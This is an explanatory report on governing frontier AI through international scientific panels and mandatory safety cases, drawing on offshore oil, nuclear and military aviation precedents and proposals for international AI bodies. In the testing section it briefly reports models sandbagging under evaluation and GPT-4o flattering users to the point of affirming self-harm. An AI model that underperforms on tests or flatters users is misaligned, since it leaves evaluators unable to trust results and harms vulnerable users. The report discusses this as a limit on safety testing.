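# International Scientific Panels and Safety Cases for Governing Advanced AI

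## What a scientific panel and a safety case are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A single frontier model can write software, answer virology questions and summarise a contract, whereas older programs each did one job. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a handful of companies do it. A model's developer is the company that trains it and decides on its release. Governments worry that these models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and that more capable models might act outside human control.

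Governments have two main ways to find out how large the risks of advanced AI are. They can convene a scientific panel, a group of experts that assesses the existing evidence on behalf of all of them, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate change. Or they can require each developer to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use. Britain imposed the same requirement on the operators of offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988.

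### What developers know and what tests can show

The company that develops a frontier model holds most of the evidence about it. The developer knows what data went into the model, which safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies keep much of this private, partly for legitimate reasons such as security and trade secrets. The leading companies also run models internally that are more capable than any they have released. Outside scientists who doubt a result can rarely repeat the work, because almost nobody else can afford the training run.

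Even with full access, testers can't easily prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model writes working attack code once, it clearly can, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompts or withheld tools that a criminal would have. Some models also underperform when tested, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the worst behaviour that testers find as only a lower bound on the worst that the model could do. It gives an example from April 2025, when OpenAI's tests reportedly missed how far its model GPT-4o would go in flattering users. The model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some of them, including self-harm.

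Statistics also limits what testing can show. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 such trials, it could still be about one in a thousand, which is high for a product with millions of users. This bound assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

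### The scientific panel

A scientific panel reviews existing research and reports what it shows as a whole. It does not normally run its own tests, and it usually has no power over developers. The United Nations says the forty experts on its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI analyse existing research and write an annual report, but set no rules and enforce no standards. Such a report can be useful even where the science is unsettled, since governments can learn from it what researchers disagree about. The UN panel wrote its preliminary report under a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus.

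Scientific panels deliberately lack the power to regulate. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, argue that keeping assessment apart from regulation preserves a panel's scientific credibility, and that governments more readily take up findings from a body that cannot bind them. The panel therefore depends on others to act. Because it cannot compel disclosure, it also has to work with what companies and independent researchers choose to publish, so it can describe the risks of frontier models as a class far better than it can judge whether a particular model should go on sale.

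### The safety case and the burden of proof

A safety case consists of a claim about one system in one setting, evidence for that claim, and an argument that connects them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. The claim is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such an event because it stays below a red line for each of a series of dangerous abilities. The evidence consists of test reports, the findings of outside experts who attacked the model, and a forecast of how much better users might get it to perform after release. The claim allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools, and the developer must write a new case once the improvement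 exceeds that margin. Buhl and colleagues use the sketch only to show the form of a safety case and do not vouch for its soundness.

A safety case depends mainly on its argument, because no feasible series of tests could show directly that a disaster has a yearly chance below one in ten million. Someone has to reason from what the testers tried to what they did not. For example, if a model fails a set of questions about growing viruses, that failure is evidence, but the developer still has to explain why such a model could not help a novice in a laboratory, and why the testers can be confident that they tried hard enough. Writing down each step of the argument gives critics specific claims to challenge.

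A safety case also starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, which the developer has to overturn. Uncertainty about whether a model has dangerous abilities is therefore a reason not to release it. If an authority could stop a release only by demonstrating danger, the developer could release the model as long as nobody had found such an ability. Buhl and colleagues defend placing the burden on developers on practical grounds, since developers have more information, money and expertise than regulators do. The main alternative is a rulebook in which the regulator prescribes the tests and safeguards. Rules are clearer, often cheaper to follow and easier for outsiders to scrutinise, but whoever writes them has to know which precautions are sufficient, and experts have little confidence about that for frontier AI.

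The burden on the developer has force only if someone can reject the safety case. A developer that writes a safety case for its own management can accept a weak one. A mandatory safety case prevents this because the law requires it and an authority must accept it before the activity may go ahead.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous abilities. A regulator that applied the presumption strictly to such a system would have to reject every safety case, which would amount to a ban. A lenient regulator would approve documents that prove little. Safety engineers call this second outcome "paper safety", which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the safety argument put before it.

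### Tests, audits, certificates, licences and inspections

Several other instruments produce or use some of the same evidence, and it helps to keep them apart from the safety case itself.

A test result records what a system did under set conditions. Aircraft makers test what a bird strike does to a propeller, and the result is one piece of evidence in the argument that the aircraft is safe. Feakins and colleagues stress that most of that argument concerns engineering decisions made throughout development. They object that much work on AI safety cases starts with tests of a finished model, whereas a safety case in aviation or defence covers a system from its first design to its retirement.

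An audit compares conduct or performance with a standard or a policy. An auditor might confirm that a developer ran every test its policy promised, even though the policy was too weak to catch the danger. A certificate attests that a product met a fixed standard. The label on a fire door, for example, shows that doors of that type withstood a furnace test for a set number of minutes, but not whether the building has enough exits.

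A licence is permission to do something, and a safety case can supply the reasons for granting it. In nuclear power, the regulator must approve a safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate a plant. An inspection examines the facility directly, as when an official boards an oil platform and starts the fire pumps that its safety case relies on.

### Capability thresholds and compute thresholds

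Hardly anyone proposes a safety case for every chatbot, so a regime must specify when its requirements apply. One way is to set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards or a halt are required. Many of these thresholds appear in safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers state which risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. In a typical example from the *International AI Safety Report*, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer tightens security, adds controls on the model's release and monitors its use in real time.

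A threshold based on a model's abilities tracks the danger itself, but someone has to measure those abilities, and tests can show that a model has an ability more easily than they can rule it out. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. In doing so, they voluntarily accepted the burden of proof on a small scale.

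The other common line is a compute threshold, which is based on the amount of computation used in training. This is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOPS, or FLOP per second, measures how fast a machine calculates. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses FLOPS for the capacity of a computing cluster and FLOP for the size of a training run. The two figures that matter most are 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 FLOP, ten times as much.

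A developer can work out its total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they actually reached. Or it can start from the model. For a standard design the total is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes out just above 10^25. For a sense of the machinery involved, *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a much smaller training effort, counts about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which took some 88,000 hours of work by B200 chips, a type of processor built for AI. At the same rate, 10^25 FLOP would keep 10,000 of those chips busy for about eight days, and 10^26 FLOP for about eighty.

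In the European Union, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is treated as posing systemic risk unless shown otherwise. An American executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Both figures are from Ansari's survey in *Beyond Training* (2026). Crossing a threshold can have different consequences under different rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify thresholds. Those four would prohibit training above a limit that ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, depending on the proposal. Three of them would also require a licence or monitoring for training above a lower threshold, set between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP.

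Training computation is easier to measure than danger, and a developer can estimate it before a training run starts, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model will be. Ansari, drawing on earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways to get a frontier-level model while staying under a compute threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model already trained, or let the finished model use more computation on each answer. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model compensates by using more computation when it answers. He concludes that compute thresholds work as a first screen but cannot be a regime's only basis. They also depend on developers' own reports of training computation, which no existing regime has an independent technical means of verifying,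 according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

### Four questions for every regime

A panel generally has to rely on evidence that others have published, whereas a mandatory safety case requires the developer to produce the evidence and explain why it is enough. A compute threshold may determine which developers this requirement covers.

The developer's own management, a regulator, or an independent evaluator may judge a safety case. An independent evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's safety claims. Whoever judges the case has to understand the material. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that haste and AI-written documents now make it possible to produce a coherent-looking safety case without the human understanding that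 such a case used to demonstrate.

If the evidence falls short, the consequence can be bad press, a fine, a refused licence, an order to stop, or nothing at all. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable.

Anyone can check a scientific panel's report against the published studies it cites. Safety cases are harder to check from outside because they may be long, technical and partly secret, and because approval depends on a reviewer's judgement, which can be wrong or unduly favour industry. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review cases, explain individual decisions or submit to audits.

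## Safety cases in offshore oil, nuclear power and military aviation, 1965 to 2012

Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. The Nuclear Installations Act of that year forbids anyone to run a reactor without a licence, and the regulator attaches conditions to each licence. One standard condition requires the licence holder to produce safety cases for the plant from design to decommissioning. Another requires it to use the safety case to set limits that staff must keep to when running the plant, such as a maximum temperature. The holder must also control modifications and review its safety cases periodically. The regulator can withhold consent for a reactor to restart after a maintenance shutdown, or order the plant to stop.

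Other industries adopted safety cases in response to accidents. Before that, according to Buhl and colleagues, safety in energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly meant following set rules for product design. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that such rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole.

### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

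On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. The day shift had taken a safety valve off one of the platform's two condensate pumps for maintenance and closed the opening with a metal plate. When the other pump failed that night, the night shift started the first one without knowing that its valve was missing. Gas leaked from the pump and exploded. The fire then burst the pipelines that carried gas to and from neighbouring platforms. The fire pumps did not start automatically because the crew had set them to manual to protect divers in the water. Many of the men gathered in the accommodation block to wait for an evacuation and died there in the smoke.

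Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. The Department of Energy, which then regulated offshore safety, had inspected the platform weeks before the disaster, and Cullen found its inspections too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. He recommended that each operator submit a safety case for each installation, showing that it had identified the major hazards and put appropriate controls in place. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

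Parliament received the new rules, *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, in November 1992. They are "goal-setting", meaning that they state what the operator must achieve and let it choose how. Operators of existing installations had until 30 November 1993 to submit their safety cases, and HSE then had two years to assess them and agree any improvements. Oil & Gas Journal's *Deadlines Set for New U.K. Offshore Safety Rules* reported that the head of HSE's offshore division had warned companies that HSE might not finish by November 1995 if they submitted late. After that date, no installation could operate without an accepted safety case.

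### From submission to revision

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* require the operator of a working platform to submit a safety case that includes scale diagrams of the installation, the maximum number of people on board, the equipment for controlling wells and the arrangements for protecting people. The operator must also state performance standards, list any remedial work and show that its management system is adequate. It must support its safety argument with a "suitable and sufficient" quantitative risk assessment, which identifies the hazards and calculates how often each might occur and how much harm it would do.

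The 1992 Regulations required operators to submit separate safety cases for the design of a new platform and for its abandonment. The abandonment case was due at least six months before decommissioning started. HSE had received thirteen design cases by March 1995 and complained that some had come too late to influence the project. A detailed design case is almost bound to be late, because the details emerge only as the project advances.

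HSE examined each submission in two stages, according to *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* (1994), Hudson's account from inside the regulator. Staff first checked that the document held enough information for an assessment. Specialists then reviewed it topic by topic under a case manager. They raised any serious concern with the operator in an "issue note", and HSE would not reject a safety case until the operator had a chance to respond. The case manager then recommended acceptance or rejection, and HSE told the operator and the workforce its decision.

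By the end of March 1995 HSE had sent 13 notes on issues that operators had to resolve before acceptance and 575 on issues that might prevent it. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) examined the results of these notes in a limited sample of cases. About 10 per cent led to a tangible safety improvement, 45 per cent produced a clearer argument, and operators settled the other 45 per cent by sending more information. The changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each. On one floating platform the operator replaced six mooring lines. The owner of one drilling rig could not show that the risks to the crew were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading the rig, so the owner withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain.

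These counts probably understate the effect of the review, because operators knew that HSE would probe their work and may have fixed problems before submitting it. HSE made this point itself but conceded that the effect was hard to measure.

Under the 1992 Regulations, HSE accepts a safety case by notifying the operator that it is satisfied with the case made for health and safety. Acceptance doesn't certify that no accident will happen, and the operator remains responsible. Once a safety case is accepted, the operator must follow the health and safety procedures described in it, and failing to do so is a crime. One defence is that following the procedure would have endangered people and there was no time to revise the safety case.

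The operator must revise the safety case when it makes a major modification. The 1992 regime also had a three-year review cycle, which is now five years. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* explains that the operator must now send HSE a summary within 28 days of finishing a review. HSE can order a review at any time, and is most likely to do so if it suspects that the document no longer matches the installation. Inspectors found such a mismatch when they visited one platform after its safety case had been accepted. The operator had claimed credit for explosion relief based on the original drawings, but plant added since then put that conclusion in doubt.

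### As low as reasonably practicable

The 1992 Regulations require the operator to reduce the risk from major accidents to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The test goes back to a 1949 coal-mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so the employer must still take a precaution whose burden only slightly exceeds its benefit.

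HSE added numerical limits, first for nuclear power stations in 1988 and then for industry generally in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for a worker in almost any circumstances. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public exposed to someone else's activity. HSE treats a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the upper and lower limits, the operator has to show that the risk is ALARP.

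A steel production platform from 1978, one of thirteen installations in HSE's evaluation, shows how the numbers work. It had 155 people on board, and HSE doubled this to 310 to include workers on shore leave. The operator put the yearly risk of death for each worker at 3.9 in 1,000 before its planned improvements and 0.83 in 1,000 after them. The expected number of deaths per year is the number of workers multiplied by the individual risk:

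Before: 310 × 0.0039 ≈ 1.21

After: 310 × 0.00083 ≈ 0.26

The first figure for individual risk is almost four times HSE's limit, so the operator could not have defended it on cost. The second is just inside the limit, so the ALARP test applies. Suppose a further fire wall would lower each worker's yearly risk by 0.2 in 1,000 for twenty years. It would prevent 310 × 0.0002 × 20 = 1.24 deaths on average. If the operator values each prevented death at £1 million, roughly the figure HSE used in 2001, the benefit is £1.24 million. A £3 million wall would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the operator would probably have to build it, because the cost is only about two and a half times the benefit and the risk is close to the limit. It could reasonably refuse to spend £30 million. HSE has no fixed multiplier at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so whether the operator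 must pay an amount between these two is a matter of judgement.

The inputs are also uncertain. Hudson reported that operators used widely different assumptions about how much heat, blast or smoke kills a person. Some took "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment to mean that they did not need to do one.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had most probably escaped during the refuelling and reached a very hot air duct nearby. The danger had existed for decades, and it had increased when the aircraft was adapted for air-to-air refuelling.

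The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005 for the ministry's Nimrod project team, with the defence research company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems presented the work as complete without making clear to its customer that it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified. The project team failed to check the work properly, and QinetiQ endorsed it without reading BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave found that all three had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. He judged that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

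Under the ministry's arrangement, the Nimrod project team commissioned, paid for and accepted the safety case, and was also responsible for keeping the aircraft in service. Unlike in the offshore regime, no outside authority had to be satisfied before the aircraft could fly. Britain created a separate Military Aviation Authority in 2010, after the review.

Haddon-Cave also wanted shorter documents, written by people who knew the aircraft, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases.

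### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that bad workmanship alone did not explain the Nimrod failure. People trying to show that something is true tend to notice evidence for it and overlook or explain away evidence against it, a tendency known as confirmation bias. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will therefore tend to conclude that it is. Leveson wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, because hazard analysis is most useful when it finds dangers nobody had thought of.

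Defenders of safety cases reply that a proper one already works this way. Feakins and colleagues describe a process in which engineers identify hazards, assess and control them, and only then build the argument from the results. On this view, Nimrod shows what happens when an organisation writes the argument without doing that work. Practitioners had noticed the problem before Leveson wrote. In 2008, Tim Kelly, a leading developer of safety-case methods, criticised safety cases that sit unused on a shelf.

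They also point to the reviewer, who looks for flaws the author missed. Hudson gives an example that supports both sides. Some early offshore safety cases contained analyses showing that the risk to people sheltering from a major fire was not ALARP, but the operators tried to justify the risk by arguing that workers could put on breathing apparatus. This is the kind of reasoning Leveson warned about, and HSE's assessors caught it. The reply is therefore persuasive only where the reviewer is competent and independent, since a nominally independent adviser made no difference in the Nimrod case.

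### Whether safety cases reduced accidents

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Disasters are too rare to provide such evidence quickly. If a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha happened on average once in twenty years, and the new rules did nothing to change that, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of a twenty-year period without one.

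HSE's evaluation is the most detailed attempt at an answer, but it measured predicted risk instead of accidents. HSE took thirteen safety cases with enough data and compared the operators' own risk estimates before and after planned improvements. Across the thirteen installations, expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70 per cent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of this reduction. The installations housed about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce, and nobody had tested whether they were representative. Some of the improvements had not yet been made.

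HSE also did not attribute the whole reduction to the Regulations. Companies had already changed equipment after Piper Alpha, other new laws applied at the same time, and some operators were rebuilding old platforms for commercial reasons. A year later, Baily (1996) overstated the finding in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, saying that individual risk "had been reduced by about 70% through the safety case regime".

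The evaluation also included surveys by Aberdeen University. Of 21 companies, nine said the Regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report. Among the 1,102 workers who returned a questionnaire, 72 per cent felt more confident that someone was managing or reducing the risks. More than a fifth thought HSE itself wrote the safety cases, so the workers' confidence is weak evidence about the safety cases themselves. Complying with the Regulations had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Managers valued the new focus on risk but complained about the paperwork.

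The United States, by contrast, kept a largely prescriptive regime in its waters until 2010. The Minerals Management Service wrote detailed technical rules, and its inspectors checked installations against them. It also collected the government's oil revenue, a conflict of interest much like the one Britain had removed after Piper Alpha. On 20 April 2010 a well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. The crew had misread a pressure test meant to show whether the well was sealed. Federal rules did not require that test or include guidance on interpreting it.

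The presidential commission on the disaster reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that between 2004 and 2009 the offshore industry had more than four times as many deaths per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. The difference appears to favor the European approach, but it can't isolate the effect of safety cases. The European figures include Norway, which sets goals for operators without requiring a British-style safety case. The Gulf also has many small, old platforms, and countries may count deaths differently. Prescriptive rules did not prevent empty paperwork either, since BP's approved spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses, which do not live there, among the local wildlife.

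### What the regime depended on

A safety case is valid only for the system it describes, so the method works best where designs change slowly. An oil platform stays in place for decades, and the operator usually plans major modifications well ahead. Even so, a few years of alterations undermined the explosion analysis Hudson described, and Nimrod's fire risk grew through modifications to an old design. Daily practice can also drift from what the safety case describes. Baily noted that onshore project teams and consultants had written most of the offshore documents, and that platform workers often found them hard to relate to their jobs.

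The calculations also need data on past failures. Engineers can estimate how often a valve leaks because many similar valves have been in service for years, and HSE began collecting reports of offshore gas and oil leaks after Cullen recommended it. Estimates were poor where there was little experience to draw on. HSE listed ship collisions among the risks for which the industry's models and data might be inadequate.

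The last requirement is a regulator that can refuse a safety case. HSE accepted all 225 safety cases for existing installations by the deadline of November 1995, but it accepted many only after the operators committed to major improvements, and one operator withdrew its rig instead. Operators had good reason to negotiate, since operating without an accepted safety case was about to become a crime. HSE accepted many of the cases before the improvements were complete, so it then had to make sure that operators kept their promises. A later HSE inspection programme found companies willing to tolerate greater deterioration in the equipment and systems that guard against major accidents instead of repairing them.

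## Proposals for international AI bodies and the models they copied, 1988 to 2025

HSE could refuse a safety case because Britain had legal authority over the platforms in its waters. No single government has that kind of authority over frontier AI. A developer can train a model in one country, run it in another and sell access almost everywhere, and a criminal can use it against people in any of those places. Politicians and researchers therefore began to propose international bodies for AI, most of them based on existing organisations.

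*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts these ideas into four types. A Commission on Frontier AI would work out what experts agree on, as the IPCC does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. It would follow the example of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A Frontier AI Collaborative would bring the technology to countries that cannot afford to develop it, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with vaccines, but it might spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones. An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computers, as the CERN laboratory does for particle physics, but it might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models they need to study. Only the Commission and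 the Governance Organization would assess or control risk, and most later proposals develop one or the other.

### The IPCC and the calls for an "IPCC for AI"

Scientists met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985 to discuss the warming climate. These meetings led to the creation of the IPCC in 1988, according to Pouget's *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* (2024). Governments decide whether the IPCC should prepare a report, and they agree on its outline. The secretariat then invites governments and organisations to nominate experts. A Bureau of senior scientists chooses the report's authors from these nominees, aiming to balance disciplines, regions, gender and levels of experience, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*. Scientists who are not chosen can register as reviewers. One recent report had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers,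 according to Ho and colleagues.

IPCC authors do not vote. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), they argue until they agree, and where they can't, they express the uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary, in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must answer every comment in writing, and the IPCC publishes the answers (IPCC, 2024). Scientific American reported that more than 600 experts sent over 30,000 comments on the first two drafts of one report.

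Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. For a 2019 report on land, delegates from the IPCC's 195 member governments had five days, plus one in reserve, to agree on every word of about 40 pages, one of its authors wrote in ECO Magazine. Governments also accept the long chapters behind the summary without discussing them line by line. Under IPCC rules, the authors may afterwards change those chapters only to correct minor errors or to make them consistent with the approved summary.

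A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later, but the approval session also gives that government a chance to weaken the sentence. *Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on these sessions, calls them the last opportunity to "contain, control or elevate" what the IPCC has written about climate change. In 2014 delegates removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by national income from the summary of the report on cutting emissions. The charts stayed in the full report, where far fewer people read them. Every amendment has to be consistent with the report's chapters, so delegates cannot insert whatever they like.

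Bommasani credits the IPCC with broad changes in international practice that have improved climate outcomes. The timing partly supports this, since governments signed the UN climate convention two years after the first assessment and the Paris Agreement a year after the fifth was complete. But yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent above their 1988 level. The IPCC made it hard for governments to dispute the basic science, as it was set up to do, but it had no power to make them act on it.

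Critics also call the IPCC slow and cautious. A full assessment appears every five to seven years, according to Climate Words' *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. The usual example of caution is the 2007 projection that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The panel left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because it thought the published research was too limited to support an estimate. It said so openly, but many readers took 59 centimetres as the upper limit.

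Canada and France were the first governments to try to copy the IPCC for AI. In December 2018 Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence explicitly modeled on the IPCC. The United States objected, and the plan shrank. The Global Partnership on AI started work in 2020 instead, with 15 founding members and a secretariat at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies. Its expert groups ran projects and wrote reports on subjects such as responsible AI and the future of work, but it never produced a regular assessment that governments approved.

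The idea returned in September 2023, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, asked for a panel like the IPCC. In October, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made the same request in the *Financial Times*. Under all these plans, governments would nominate or appoint the experts, and the panel would assess the evidence. Developers would have no duties and would disclose only what they chose to.

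Ho and colleagues thought such a commission worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that it could build a consensus, particularly if it sought broad political representation. The IPCC could draw on established science and on temperature records that anyone could analyse. Research on the risks of advanced AI was sparse, and experts disagreed even about whether an extinction risk existed. With so little settled science, a panel of experts nominated by governments would be more exposed to those governments' political interests. The IPCC's timetable would also be too slow for AI. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, less than one IPCC cycle apart, and by one estimate GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computation to train.

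*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget and Dennis, 2024) proposed several complementary reports instead of one. The UN would run a slow process that involved officials from as many countries as possible and covered benefits as well as risks, so that governments with little interest in catastrophic risk had a reason to take part. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* describes the other half of the plan, in which a separate body would rely on academics, publish more often on the extreme risks of powerful systems, and pass its findings to the UN. No single panel would then have to be both fast and universally accepted. A similar division emerged between the expert-written International AI Safety Report, from 2024, and the UN panel that the General Assembly established in August 2025. *Four Ways the International Scientific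 Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (Global Observatory, 2025) describes the negotiation over the UN panel, led by Costa Rica and Spain, as arduous.

Bommasani argues that summarising evidence is not enough, because nobody organises AI researchers to work out what they jointly believe about policy. He proposes that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, do this. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in 2024 and can assemble the experts, but it also depends heavily on funding from the AI industry. Bommasani responds that the conference already manages conflicts of interest when it reviews papers. This answer is weak, because a reviewer with a conflict can step aside from one paper, while industry researchers make up a large part of the community whose consensus NeurIPS would announce.

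### The Montreal Protocol

Ho and colleagues list another scientific precedent, the panel that studies ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol. This 1987 treaty controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its expert panels are much more closely tied to binding decisions than the IPCC is.

The treaty requires its members to reassess their controls at least every four years, using expert reports. One panel covers the atmosphere, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third, which includes engineers from industry, covers substitutes and their cost. The members can then tighten the limits on any chemical already in the treaty. They try for consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed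 members. The new limit binds every member about six months after formal notice, without further ratification. Governments used this procedure in 1990 to replace a planned 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 to bring the date forward to 1996.

A country that wants to keep using a banned chemical must show that the use is necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and that no acceptable alternative exists. The technology panel reviews the request and the members decide. Asthma inhalers qualified for years. The applicant carries the burden of proof, as in a safety case.

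Several AI proposals have a similar structure, although they more often cite the climate treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the main ones. Villalobos and Maas recommend a framework convention, in which states first agree on general aims and institutions and add detailed protocols later. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list nine protocols that such a convention might include. Miotti and Wasil propose a treaty whose members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review a limit on training computation.

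The ozone treaty worked under favourable conditions. Scientists could measure the hole over Antarctica, and the few companies that made most of the CFCs were developing substitutes they could sell. Multiplying the amount of each chemical by a factor for its destructiveness gave a reasonable measure of the damage. Frontier AI also has few producers, and governments could count computation much as they counted tonnes of CFCs. But computation is a poor measure of harm, and no developer has a safer product that can replace a frontier model. A limit on training would therefore cost AI companies far more than the phase-out cost the chemical industry, so the countries where those companies are based would find it harder to accept a two-thirds vote to tighten the limit.

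### Aviation audits and the certification of countries

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) dates from the Chicago Convention of 1944. It sets minimum standards for matters such as pilot licences and the airworthiness of aircraft, and each government applies them to its own airlines. Since 1999 ICAO has also audited the governments. Its auditors check whether a country's aviation law gives the regulator enough power, whether the regulator employs enough qualified inspectors, and whether it makes airlines fix the faults those inspectors find. The auditors do not inspect aircraft to decide whether they may fly.

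ICAO can't ground an airline, but countries can refuse to let it in. The Chicago Convention obliges states to recognise each other's certificates only if the issuing state meets the minimum standards. When auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's regulator in 2015, Japan and South Korea refused new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand reorganised its regulator and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017. Thai airlines' need for access to foreign airports gave Thailand a reason to change that an audit report alone would not have given.

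Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies or AI models. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* lists the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and its maritime counterpart among the precedents. The IAIO would go further than ICAO, which does not certify countries.

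Under this plan, a developer would need a licence from its own government to train a model above a compute threshold, and would have to protect the model against theft. Trager and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Companies that rent out computing power would refuse unlicensed customers. Governments would write the international standards into national law and enforce them. To keep its certificate, a country would have to ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and might have to stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The IAIO would set the standards and check the governments' oversight, without needing to inspect the models themselves.

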